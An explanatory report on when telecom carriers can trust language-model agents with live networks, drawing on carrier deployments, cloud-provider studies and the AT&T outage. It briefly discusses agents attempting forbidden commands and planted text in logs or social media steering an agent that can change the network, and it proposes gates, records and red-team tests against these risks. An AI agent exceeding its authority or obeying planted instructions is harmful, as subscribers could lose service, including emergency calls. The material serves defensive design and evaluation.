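# Trustworthiness Requirements for Language Model Agents in Telecom Network Operations

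## How is a telecom network run, and what would a language model agent do in it?

A telecom network is the equipment and software that carries calls, messages and data between phones, homes, businesses and the wider internet. Companies called carriers run the public networks and rely on engineers to operate and repair them. Carriers have automated parts of this work for decades and are now adding agents. An agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that can read and write instructions) chooses actions over several steps, carries them out through tools and reads the results. A tool is any function the agent can call, from a log search to a command that changes a router. According to *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026), agents in networks now analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and the longer-term ambition is for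 them to decide and act without a person. That last step is hard because a wrong command can cut off a region, whereas a wrong recommendation wastes some of an engineer's time.

### The network and the software above it

A mobile network has three main parts. The radio access network consists of the radio sites, whose base stations divide the spectrum among nearby phones and hand a moving phone from one site to the next. Transport is the fibre, microwave links and routers that join those sites to the rest of the network. The core consists of the central systems that check who a subscriber is, track the phone's location and connect its traffic to the internet. Many carriers also keep servers at the edge of the network, close to the radio sites, for services that need faster responses than a distant data centre can provide.

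Software can already control each of these parts, as *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes. In newer radio networks, a controller runs small applications, some of which adjust the radio in less than a second while others set policy more slowly. In transport, a central controller holds a map of the whole network and computes the routes. A 5G core is a collection of programs that call each other over web-style interfaces, which other software can also use. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that every part of a network offers observables, such as counters, logs and alarms, and actuators, such as settings and programming interfaces. Software with access only to the observables can only monitor the network. Write authority, the permission to change the state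 of the network or of a customer account, requires access to the actuators.

A carrier manages its network equipment with operations support systems (OSS), which keep an inventory of the network, collect alarms and measurements, track trouble tickets and send settings to devices, often through a management system from each equipment vendor. Its business support systems (BSS) hold records of customers, orders, tariffs and bills. An agent in customer service works mostly in the BSS, where a mistake usually affects one account at a time. A mistake by an agent in the OSS can affect more people, because the agent may have access to a router that serves thousands.

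Engineers watch the network around the clock from a network operations centre. They handle alarms, which devices raise automatically; tickets, which track a problem until someone solves it; and planned changes such as software upgrades, which they usually schedule at night. A large carrier's equipment raises more alarms in a day than a control room can meaningfully read, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026). TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), a guide from an industry association of carriers and vendors, classes all work that needs no site visit, including analysis, decisions, dispatch and remote repair, as operations-centre work. Installing equipment or replacing a circuit board is site work.

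### Commands, data models and intents

The oldest way to change a device is the command line. An engineer logs in to a router and types commands in the vendor's language. To switch off a port, for example, she selects it and types `shutdown`. On many devices, each line takes effect as soon as she presses Enter. The device replies in text formatted for people to read. An agent can type the same commands, but any program meant to check them has to interpret free text in several vendors' languages.

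Structured data models replace the typed text with something closer to a form. YANG is a language for defining these forms. A YANG model lists a device's settings, the type of each and the values it may take. In the standard model for network ports, for example, the field `enabled` can only be true or false. The NETCONF protocol sends the completed form to the device and retrieves the current settings. Devices that support the relevant options can hold new settings as a draft, check them against the model and apply them all at once. The check catches misspelt fields and out-of-range numbers, but not mistakes that fit the model. Setting `enabled` to false on the wrong port passes the check and still disconnects anyone who relies on that port.

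An intent states the result wanted from the network, without the steps to produce it. One example, from *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) by the NGMN Alliance, an association led by mobile carriers, is to keep latency (the delay on the connection) at 15 milliseconds. The steps may change from hour to hour while the intent stays the same. Ameur and colleagues divide the life of an intent into five stages, in which software captures the requirement, translates it into settings for each part of the network, resolves conflicts with other requests for the same resources, activates the settings, and keeps measuring whether the network still meets the requirement.

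Current standards require intents to be written in structured files, so whoever writes an intent must know the data model. A language model could translate a plain-language request into that format. This is convenient, but it moves the risk to the translation, where an ambiguous sentence can become very precise settings that nobody wanted. The older interfaces also remain in use, because a program still has to send NETCONF messages or issue commands to carry out an intent.

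### What an agent does, step by step

An agent works in a cycle. A program gives the language model a task, some instructions and a list of tools. The model reads these, reasons about what information the task requires and writes a request to call one tool, for example to get the error counters of one port over the last hour. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then requests another call, or stops and reports.

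The model only writes text. Its requests affect the network only when another program carries them out, so a carrier can place a gate (a check outside the model) between a request and its execution. Zhang and colleagues see recent systems moving towards this arrangement, in which the model gathers evidence and drafts a change, while the authority to make the change stays with established controllers and approval procedures.

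Two open protocols are becoming common for these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by the AI company Anthropic, links an agent to its tools. A server in front of the alarm system, for example, publishes a list of the tools it offers, with a written description and an input schema for each. The agent fetches the list, picks a tool and sends its call in a standard format. Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that lists its role and skills, and other agents can send it tasks and collect the results. In an example from Park and Lee's *From Automation to Autonomy*, a Samsung research article, an agent responsible for a whole service splits a problem between a radio agent and a core agent and coordinates their work. Standards groups have not yet decided whether to adopt the two protocols as they are or add telecom extensions. MCP can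 carry a command that restarts a router in the same format as a log query, so a carrier has to decide for itself which tools an agent may call.

Most network automation today contains no language model. A script follows a fixed sequence. In Park and Lee's example, it checks the alarm, identifies the affected component, consults the performance data and applies a known remedy; if the situation differs from what the script's writer expected, the process breaks down and an engineer takes over. Some scripts don't check the effects of their actions, which Zhang and colleagues call open-loop automation. A closed loop measures the network, acts on it and adjusts based on the result.

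Reinforcement-learning optimisers are closed loops that improve by trial. The optimiser changes a setting, receives a score computed from network measurements and gradually moves towards settings that score better. TM Forum gives the example of saving energy at base stations, where the optimiser adjusts the thresholds in the power-saving policy. Such an optimiser takes in a few numbers and sets a few others, so it cannot read a ticket or a vendor's manual, or conclude that the real problem is a damaged cable. But it can only change its settings within the range its designers allowed, which is a considerable advantage in a live network.

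An agent is less predictable but can handle a wider range of problems. It can combine a customer's complaint, a log file and a wiring record, even if they were not designed to be used together, and try another remedy if the first fails. But it may handle the same ticket differently on different days, and engineers cannot review its steps in advance because it chooses them as it works. It is also slow compared with radio control, where the faster loops act within 10 milliseconds to a second. The NGMN Alliance therefore expects agents to complement the specialised optimisers, calling them as tools and reasoning more slowly about the harder trade-offs.

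### The autonomy levels

TM Forum uses a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much of this work has passed from people to software. It scores execution, awareness (collecting and cleaning data), analysis, decision, and intent handling separately. ETSI's *TS 128 100* (2024), the European edition of a specification from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, divides the work in the same way but uses slightly different level names.

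| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 Partial | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 High | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

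At level 2, a closed loop follows fixed rules for particular equipment. At level 3, the rules are programmable and the system adjusts itself within certain parts of the network, but people still share in the analysis and decisions. At level 4, the system does both across several parts of the network at once, though people still set the objective. It also makes predictions, so it can act before customers notice a fault. TM Forum describes this change as a move from systems assisting people to people assisting systems.

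TM Forum awards level 4 validation for a single scenario, meaning one kind of operation in one part of the network, and not for a carrier's whole network, as Telecoms Tech News explains. TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) describes one such scenario, fault management in the radio access network. By June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 carriers, and more than 35 at a single event in November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). Yet NGMN Alliance placed most carriers at level 2 or 3 in August 2026, and in a TM Forum survey cited by Telecoms Tech News, only 21% of respondents put their operations overall at level 3 or above.

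People still make some decisions at Level 4, despite what the table implies. Under TM Forum's target for fault management at that level, engineers still review high-risk commands. At every level, the ETSI specification gives decisions reviewed by a person priority over the system's own. The scale also records only who does a task, not how well they do it. A system that makes bad decisions on its own could therefore be at the same level as one that is nearly always right, which is why TM Forum keeps separate indicators for results such as the average time to repair.

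### One alarm, with and without an agent

Suppose a port starts to fail at two in the morning on a router that links six radio sites to the core. This example follows the fault-management workflow in the ETSI specification: collect and filter the alarms, recognise and locate the fault, find its root cause, list the possible remedies, choose one and carry it out.

When engineers work without an agent, the night begins with several dozen alarms. Most come from the radio sites, which keep losing contact with the core, and only a few from the router. An engineer in the operations centre removes the duplicates, opens a ticket for the radio alarms and sends it to the radio team. A radio engineer logs in to two of the sites, finds the equipment healthy and passes the ticket to the transport team. A transport engineer reads the router's counters on the command line, sees errors climbing on one port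 and concludes that its optical module is failing. She could restart the port, move the traffic to a backup port or wait for a technician. She chooses the backup port, gets the shift leader's approval, types the commands and sees the alarms clear. In the morning a technician replaces the module and she closes the ticket.

Passing the ticket around took up much of that night. NGMN Alliance finds the same weakness in current automation, where rules work within one part of the network, so a fault that spans several parts needs extensive manual coordination. As an example of a remedy, it describes one agent overseeing specialist agents for each part. That arrangement would handle the failing port as follows.

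1. *Reads.* The overseeing agent fetches the alarms, the map of connections and the list of recent planned changes. It notices that all six sites depend on one router.
2. *Acts, but only in the ticket system.* It opens a single ticket for the incident, where the engineers had started from the radio alarms.
3. *Reads.* It asks the radio and transport agents to investigate. The radio agent suggests a fault at the sites, with low confidence. The transport agent reads the router's counters and reports the failing port.
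4. *Proposes.* It weighs the two answers against each other and names the optical module as the root cause, with the evidence attached.
5. *Proposes.* It drafts the change that would move the traffic to the backup port, together with the change that would undo it.
6. *Acts on the network, if it has write authority.* At level 3 an engineer may still have to approve the draft. At level 4 the system goes ahead, unless the carrier classes the command as high-risk.
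7. *Reads.* It checks that the errors have stopped and the sites are stable. If they are not, it tries another remedy or calls an engineer.
8. *Proposes.* It requests a site visit and tells the technician which module to bring. The ETSI specification leaves physical repair out of the autonomy levels altogether.

The most damaging error could come before the sixth step, even though that is the only step that changes the network and so the natural place to concentrate safeguards. If the agent wrongly attributes the radio alarms at step 4 to faults at the sites, it will draft a valid command to restart six healthy base stations, and a check of the command's form alone will not stop it.

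## Where do carriers use agents now, and with how much authority?

At least one large carrier, Deutsche Telekom, lets an agent change settings in its live radio network. Several others have announced trials or plans. Letting an agent change settings is a big step for carriers, whose existing automation mostly follows fixed policies and reacts to events, according to *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The carriers' announcements contain few measurements, but cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have published the design and error rates of language model systems in their own networks.

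### Carriers and their suppliers

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian prepares the radio network for Christmas markets, carnival parades and other large crowds. It runs on Google's Gemini models and went live in Germany in November 2025. As Deutsche Telekom described it at the launch, one agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. A second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, watches the load in real time and recommends changes. A third makes the changes, such as reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records the outcome. The first agent therefore reads text that anyone can post, and its findings influence an agent that can change the network.

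Ahead of the Mobile World Congress in March 2026, Deutsche Telekom reported that the system had triggered over 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets during its first month. The company also said that managing a major event now took around a minute instead of hours. At the launch, it had said that the time fell from roughly an hour to a few minutes. The company did not explain in either announcement how it measured the time.

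During the carnival season in February, the system identified around 130 events, each expected to draw more than 10,000 people, and monitored the 611 mobile sites serving them. Only five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted those. An error in such an adjustment would probably affect only the crowd at one event, so this is a fairly safe way to start giving an agent write authority.

A hundred actions are also too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if all of them had succeeded and were independent of one another, the true failure rate could still be almost 3% at the 95% confidence level. Deutsche Telekom's announcements give no count of the actions that failed or that engineers reversed. Public outage reports may not identify agents' failures either, because a wrong setting has the same effect whether an agent or an engineer entered it, and a carrier may record both as configuration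 errors.

Deutsche Telekom's next system, MINDR, extends the approach from the radio network to transport and the core. Its agents combine signals from all three parts, look for root causes and support repairs. The first production releases were planned for later in 2026. The carrier wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026). The RAN Guardian announcements describe no approval step. A stricter rule makes sense for the wider system, since a change in the core can affect far more people than a radio change made for a parade. The agents' authority will depend on which changes the carrier classes as critical.

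Deutsche Telekom also works with OpenAI. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reported that the partnership had moved from pilot to production by July, with uses in live calls, customer care, internal tools and network automation.

Verizon's plans cover more of its network but may not involve a language model. The US carrier is deploying a radio controller from the equipment vendor Ericsson nationwide, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). The controller runs small applications called rApps. Verizon wrote one that already removes manual work from handovers between radio technologies for customers who get their home or office internet over the mobile network. Marketing material calls rApps "AI-native", which could describe either a specialised optimiser or an agent. So although Verizon's rollout is good evidence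 that carriers will let software act without a person, it is only weak evidence that they trust language models to do so.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. Telefónica Deutschland has completed a trial with Blue Planet, a software business of the network supplier Ciena. In the trial, agents drafted proposals for complex offerings such as 5G network slices, which are parts of the network set aside for one service or customer. The agents worked in the carrier's system for coordinating services across several parts of the network, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*.

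The Australian carrier Telstra is working with Ericsson to replace human-defined workflows with systems that take an intent, then plan, validate and execute the changes (RCR Wireless News, *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center*, 2026).

*Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes Ericsson's blueprint for support systems, which would let agents coordinate customer journeys, pricing and network changes from a single intent. This would connect the BSS to the OSS, so a misread customer request could lead to a change in shared equipment unless a gate separates the two systems.

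Orange plans to extend agents' authority in steps. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, who leads Orange's cloud and software engineering, describes agents that first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across the network. He says carriers have to earn trust and prove business value at each step, and that autonomy is not a goal in itself. In *T-Mobile US on translating AI into customer experience* (Kinney, 2026), Ankur Kapoor, an executive at T-Mobile US, proposes a related test: automation matters strategically only when its effects reach the customer. RAN Guardian's published figures don't meet that test because they measure actions and minutes saved, whereas a customer would care about failed calls and slow connections.

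| Carrier | Task | Authority | Approval | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom (RAN Guardian) | Preparing radio sites for large events | Acts | No approval step described | Over 100 actions in the first month; about a minute per major event, down from hours | Deutsche Telekom |
| Deutsche Telekom (MINDR) | Finding and repairing faults across the network | Intended to act | People approve critical changes | First releases planned for 2026 | – |
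| Verizon, with Ericsson | Handovers for fixed wireless customers | Acts, possibly without a language model | No manual step | Manual work removed from the process | Verizon and Ericsson |
| Telefónica Deutschland, with Blue Planet | Designing network slices | Recommends | – | Trial completed | The two companies |
| Telstra, with Ericsson | Making network changes from intents | Intended to act | – | In development | – |
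| Orange | Network operations in general | Planned to grow from assisting to acting | Boundaries set in advance | A plan | – |

### Alibaba: ranking the suspects

Alibaba Cloud runs 87 data centres and the network that joins them. In a typical week, rule-based automation fixes 2,377 anomalies there and passes another 202 harder ones to engineers. The alerts for one incident average 26 megabytes of text, and finding the cause often takes more than ten minutes. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, which Alibaba built to help find the cause.

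BiAn receives six suspect devices from the existing monitoring system and works through them in order:

1. Language models summarise the alerts for each device, with one model prompt for each of 11 monitoring tools.
2. Further prompts check each device for seven kinds of trouble, such as congestion or a link that keeps dropping and returning.
3. Another prompt compares the devices and gives each a score for how likely it is to be the faulty one.
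4. If the scores are too close, BiAn drops the least likely devices and looks at the rest again, adding a map of their connections and a timeline of events. It does this three times and averages the rankings, because the model's answers vary.
5. An engineer receives the ranked list with explanations, checks it and decides what to do.

Alibaba calls the prompted models agents, but none of them chooses its own next step. In an early version, the agents planned their own analysis, but they often repeated actions, failed to stop, or collected so much text that their performance fell. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

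The team tested BiAn on 357 non-trivial incidents from 17 months of operation, for which engineers had later confirmed the faulty device. BiAn ranked the right device first in 95.5% of cases, compared with 86.3% for an existing tool that picks the device with the most alerts. The right device was among BiAn's top three in 99.3% of cases, which is useful because an engineer can check the second device if the first is healthy.

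Accuracy fell below 90% for high-risk incidents, where many things go wrong at once and the alerts contain more noise. These are also the incidents in which a wrong action could do the most harm. If the 202 weekly incidents resembled the test set, BiAn would put the wrong device first about nine times a week, which is acceptable when an engineer checks the list but would be a lot for a system that automatically isolates the top-ranked device.

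A bigger model did not help much. The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which the team then replaced with four other models of that generation. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 95.7% with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has over five times as many parameters as the Qwen model. The remaining errors may therefore come partly from the alerts and the design of the system around the model, though newer models could do better.

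Alibaba also measured whether BiAn saves time. A colleague of similar experience to the engineers on duty used BiAn to investigate the same incidents they were investigating by hand. The colleague found the cause 20.5% faster on average and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. Wang and colleagues concede that differences between individuals may have affected the comparison. A colleague working in parallel also has less to coordinate than the engineer responsible for the live incident, which could explain some of the gain.

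### ByteDance: a model that only reads the question

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses its language model more narrowly, only to work out what employees are asking its chatbot, NetAssistant (Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues, *NetAssistant*, 2024). The chatbot answers employees who suspect that the network is causing trouble in their applications. Software narrows more than 100 types of question down to about ten, and the model picks from those. If the question is unclear, the chatbot asks for more detail.

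A workflow written by network engineers then makes the diagnosis. It is a flowchart of checks on monitoring data, such as whether a switch responds or a link is overloaded. Most steps only read data, but a few can change the network, for instance by pausing a service on a switch to see whether that service caused an overload. Even a diagnostic tool may therefore need some write authority. ByteDance restricts certain workflows to particular people.

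In July and August 2023, employees used the chatbot 100 to 200 times on most days. ByteDance estimated that it prevented 50% to 90% of the daily requests to on-call engineers, counting a request as prevented when someone used the chatbot and did not contact an engineer afterwards. In most of these cases, the chatbot had reported that the network was healthy. Some of those employees may have given up or found the real cause elsewhere, so the estimate is better evidence of a lighter workload than of correct diagnoses.

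In a separate six-month check of correctness, ByteDance engineers reviewed the cases in which the chatbot had identified the network as the cause and found that about 10% were false alarms. Missed faults were much rarer, at 1.25% in the worst month and zero in four of the six. But the company looked for missed faults only among incidents that users had noticed, so the true figure could be higher.

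One incident shows how such a system can pass on a human mistake. A core service had slowed down, and the chatbot found lost traffic and a recent configuration change. The network team already suspected that change, and the chatbot repeated the team's conclusion to the user. Engineers later traced the fault to an older error on a different device. An agent with write authority might have undone the harmless change without fixing the fault.

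Wang and colleagues kept diagnosis in fixed workflows because they found language models poor at diagnostic logic and at processing live monitoring data. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about those of 2026.

### Meta and Baidu: wider use, fewer details

Meta's Confucius, which covers a broader range of work, is a framework on which teams build their own network management applications. By 2025 it had been running for two years and had over 60 applications, according to *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Confucius represents each job as a graph of steps with no loops, lets the models call Meta's existing management tools, and retrieves stored information when a task needs it. It relies on Meta's existing network validation methods for critical operations and has its own tests to catch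 updates that make an application worse.

Two years of use show that engineers find the system worth keeping, but not how often it would be right if nobody checked it. Similarly, the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) counts Confucius as evidence from production but finds that such records do not establish "independently assured production authority".

Meta (2026) reported in June that its investigation agents cut the time from detecting a problem to containing it by 60%. The agents follow workflows that encode how a senior engineer would proceed, including which signals to check and in what order. The figure covers Meta's infrastructure as a whole, where problems can come from a software release or a failing server as well as the network.

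The Chinese technology company Baidu has gone further towards autonomy. With researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, it built a system of agents to manage faults on millions of optical links in its AI data centres. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reached an F1 score of 97.7% and reduced fault incidents by over 60% over ten weeks of field data. An F1 score is high only if a system finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. It does not separate missed faults from false alarms, but a false alarm can cause an agent that acts to disturb a healthy link.

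### From a cloud network to a public one

The division of labour in these systems should work for carriers too. At Alibaba, simple rules handle about nine in ten anomalies, language models read the alerts for the rest, and engineers decide. BiAn looks for seven basic symptoms that do not depend on one vendor's equipment. Baidu's results may transfer best, since carriers also run many optical links and face some of the same physical faults.

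The accuracy figures are harder to apply to carriers because they depend on good monitoring. Alibaba had spent years refining its 11 tools. ByteDance collects about 12 terabytes of traffic data a day from a single data centre with 14,000 switches, and still traced most of its missed faults to places its monitoring did not cover. An agent at a carrier would have to work with whatever each vendor's management system reports.

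Radio adds problems that a data centre does not have. Phones move, buildings block signals, and a transmitter outside the carrier's network can cause interference. BiAn assumes each incident has one faulty device, but in a radio network, service can be bad while every device works as designed.

Mistakes also do more harm in carrier networks. Alibaba's engineers can usually tolerate a remedy applied to the wrong device, because data centres typically have several paths between any two points and traffic can flow around a switch isolated by mistake. A rural base station may be the only one in reach, so restarting it by mistake could cut off everyone nearby, including anyone trying to call an ambulance. ByteDance's employees can move their work to a backup cluster while engineers investigate, but a carrier's customers often have no alternative.

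## What must an agent satisfy before a carrier can trust it with a network?

On 22 February 2024, a configuration error cut off voice calls and 5G data for every user of AT&T's mobile network in the United States. A human employee made the error, so the outage shows which safeguards a network change needs regardless of who or what makes it. Three publications from 2026 add requirements specific to agents, for a total of eight, each of which a carrier can measure.

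### The AT&T outage

*February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), from the FCC, the US telecom regulator, describes an error made while AT&T was expanding its network. One employee configured a new network element incorrectly, and another put it into service at 2:42 a.m. during routine maintenance. Neighbouring equipment passed the error further into the network. At 2:45, an automatic protection mode meant to stop the problem from spreading disconnected every device.

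The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 emergency calls to 911 failed. A phone that found another carrier's signal could still reach 911, but one connected to an AT&T tower could not.

AT&T took nearly two hours to roll back the bad configuration and at least 12 to restore full service. Protection mode had disconnected every phone, and when it ended, they all tried to register again at once. This overwhelmed the systems that admit phones to the network, so for some customers the outage continued for hours after the rollback.

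Several safeguards had failed before that point. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and nothing stopped the second employee from loading it unreviewed. Neither the lab tests nor any tests after installation revealed the error. The neighbouring equipment also lacked a control that, in the FCC's judgement, would have prevented the outage. Within 48 hours AT&T searched its network for other equipment without that control and added it. It also adopted procedures that block maintenance until someone confirms that the required reviews have taken place.

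The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement…* (2024), a reminder issued to carriers that November, lists practices that would probably have prevented or limited the outage. They include a documented plan for undoing a change, a trial in a lab that imitates the real network and its load, and tests before and after the change takes effect. All of these practices had existed for almost a decade or longer.

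An agent needs the same safeguards, and a carrier has to enforce them more strictly. AT&T had a review rule that people could skip, and a model may likewise fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Three minutes passed between the change and the outage, too little time for an engineer to notice a problem, understand it and step in, so most of the protection has to come before the change.

### Three statements of the requirements

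Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) starts from the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, which the company adopted in 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Ericsson says all seven still apply to agents but need a new interpretation.

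Ericsson warns that an agent may have tools that can do far more than its task requires. It also warns that one agent's error can pass to the next, or stay in the system's memory and distort later work. It recommends human approval for dangerous operations, and safeguards written in ordinary code where the system acts too fast for a person to approve each one.

Ericsson calls such guards incorruptible because they contain no language model, but this slightly overstates their reliability. Planted text cannot override a fixed rule, but the rule will still pass a harmful change if the data it checks are wrong. The white paper also does not explain what each of the seven requirements means for an agent, so an engineer could not use it to decide which agents to accept.

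Zhang and colleagues, a group led from Nokia Bell Labs, come closer to an acceptance test. They set four conditions:

1. The part of the system that proposes a change has no authority to commit it.
2. Each proposed action has a form that software can check against data models, policies and safety rules.
3. The system introduces changes in a controlled way, monitors the result and recovers if it is not what the carrier expected.
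4. Records link each request to the information used, the checks, the actions and the outcome.

These conditions have to hold across several vendors' equipment. The system must also fail safely when measurements are missing, a tool is unavailable or a request is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian has authority over only a narrow set of radio changes around large events, so it is not really a counterexample.

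*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* adds something the other two lack, which is a way to make the requirements grow with the agent's authority. It describes four rungs. A copilot only finds and summarises information. An analyst also diagnoses faults. A planner drafts changes and may carry out a limited set of them, and a closed-loop controller acts continuously within a narrow range. A short formula defines each rung:

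$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

Here $k$ is the rung and $A_k$ is the authority that goes with it. $T_k^{\text{read}}$ is the set of tools that only fetch information, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ is the set that can change something, and $G_k$ is the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass.

In the earlier example of the failing router port, an analyst agent would have read tools for the error counters and the map of connections, but no write tools. A planner agent might have one write tool, a command that moves traffic to a backup port. Its gates might require an engineer's approval and proof that the backup port has enough capacity. The same language model could be used on either rung, because the formula describes what surrounds the model.

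A fuller version, $C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)$, is a kind of contract for each rung. $T_k$ now covers all the tools and separates those that draft a change from those that execute it. $R_k$ is the evidence the agent must collect before it draws a conclusion or acts. $U_k$ covers staged rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and $B_k$ sets limits on time, cost, uncertainty and risk. The contract is a proposed template, and no study has tested it as a whole.

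Changes on the same rung can carry different risks. Moving traffic off one port, for example, can affect a single radio site or half a city. The survey therefore also proposes a risk score for each change, which rises with the number of users or devices the change could affect, its novelty, and the share of the altered settings that existing tests do not cover. A carrier would have to choose the weights for these factors itself, and a poor choice could give a dangerous change a low score.

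### One list, with measurements

The table combines the three frameworks. It leaves out privacy and fairness, which matter most when an agent handles customers' accounts.

| Requirement | Asked mainly of | A measurement that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness within a stated scope | Model | Error rate on cases from that scope, with harmful errors counted separately |
| Willingness to report no fault | Model | Share of healthy-network cases in which the agent reports a fault or proposes a change |
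| Limited authority | System | Number of forbidden actions attempted, and number carried out |
| Independent checks | System | Share of deliberately faulty changes that the gates stop, and share of sound ones they block |
| Reversibility | System | Time from a bad change until customers have normal service again |
| Traceability | System | Share of changes that an outsider can reconstruct from the records |
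| Resistance to manipulation | Both | Increase in harmful actions when testers plant false data or instructions |
| A responsible person | Carrier | Time the named person needs to stop the agent in an unannounced drill |

A claim of **correctness** needs to specify which cases it covers, because an average can hide poor results in the cases that matter. Alibaba's BiAn was less accurate in high-risk incidents than overall. RAN Guardian's first 100 actions are also far too few to rule out rare harm. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 changes causes harm, a carrier would need about 3,000 similar, independent changes in a row without harm. Few carriers will collect that many on a live network before deciding, so they will have to rely partly on past incidents and simulations. The count may also have to start again after an update, since Zhang and colleagues want new evidence, or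 a demonstration that the old evidence still holds, whenever the models or workflows change.

**Reporting no fault** is a separate requirement because a ticket already suggests that something is broken. A carrier can test for it by including false-premise tickets, which report trouble on a healthy network. Such tickets are not unusual. At ByteDance, most of the questions that users did not take further had ended with the chatbot reporting a healthy network.

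A related skill is stopping when the evidence is too thin for any conclusion. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes scoring this as the rate at which an agent stops when evidence is insufficient, minus the rate at which it stops when evidence is sufficient. In an invented example, testers replay 100 incidents and remove an essential source of data from half of them. An agent that stops in 42 of those 50 cases, and in 6 of the 50 complete ones, scores 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that always stops or never stops scores zero. Stopping for lack of evidence is different from finding that the network is healthy, so a carrier should measure both.

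**Limited authority** should be measured by counting both the forbidden commands an agent attempts and the ones the system carries out. A refused command shows that the limit worked, but the attempt is still a warning about the model. Ericsson would limit how long an agent's permissions last as well as what they cover. For example, an agent that needs permission to move traffic at 2 a.m. does not need the same permission at noon.

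**Independent checks** are hard to judge from normal operation, because a check that blocks nothing may have received only good changes. Testers therefore have to submit bad ones. AT&T's lab tests show that a check can be in place and still miss a critical error. Testers should also count the good changes that a check blocks, since engineers will look for ways around a check that interferes with their work too often.

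The useful measures of **reversibility** are the share of faulty changes the system rolls back, the share of sound changes it rolls back needlessly, and the time to recover. The literature survey gives an invented case of 40 trial changes, 20 of them with a planted fault, in which the system rolls back 18 of the faulty changes and 2 of the sound ones. It therefore catches 90% of the faulty changes and needlessly undoes 10% of the sound ones, but a carrier couldn't tell that from the overall rollback rate of 50%. The AT&T outage suggests measuring recovery time until customers have service again, since service took 12 hours to return even though the old configuration was back in about two.

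For **traceability**, the record of an agent's work should include the policy version in force, the evidence the agent retrieved, every tool call with its result, the change itself, and the checks that allowed it. The record also needs protection against later editing. An engineer who was not on duty can then try to work out from the record alone what happened and why the system allowed it.

**Resistance to manipulation** is the requirement that current models are least able to meet by themselves. A model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, so it may mistake a sentence in a log for a command. Ericsson reports that no known defence against this is highly successful. A carrier can run the same tasks with and without planted text and compare the results, but it should expect some attacks to get past the model and should rely on the limits around the model.

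**A responsible person** must answer for the agent, which cannot be responsible for itself. The literature survey assigns this role to the owner of the deployment, who answers for the authority granted, the design of the gates, the monitoring and the recovery. Because each team controls different equipment, the teams must agree on who may decide what when a fault crosses the radio network, transport and the core. Naming the responsible person on a form is not enough. A drill shows whether she can do the job in practice, for example whether she can switch the agent off without first spending 40 minutes finding out how.

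### What the model must do and what the system must do

Most of these requirements concern the system around the model. This helps carriers, which usually buy the model from someone else but can build permissions, gates and records themselves. A better model does not remove the need for these controls. Even if the model never made a mistake, a carrier would still need a record to show an auditor why a change had gone ahead.

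The division is less clear for correctness. An agent's accuracy depends on its tools, its instructions and the data it can access, so *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* attributes test results to the whole system unless a study has isolated the model's contribution.

Gates can make up for some of the model's errors. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them harmful, and the gates catch 90% of the harmful ones. Two harmful changes then reach the network. This estimate holds only if the gates are equally likely to catch each harmful change, whatever led the agent to propose it. If the agent and the gates both rely on the same outdated map of connections, they will tend to be wrong about the same changes, and more than two will get through.

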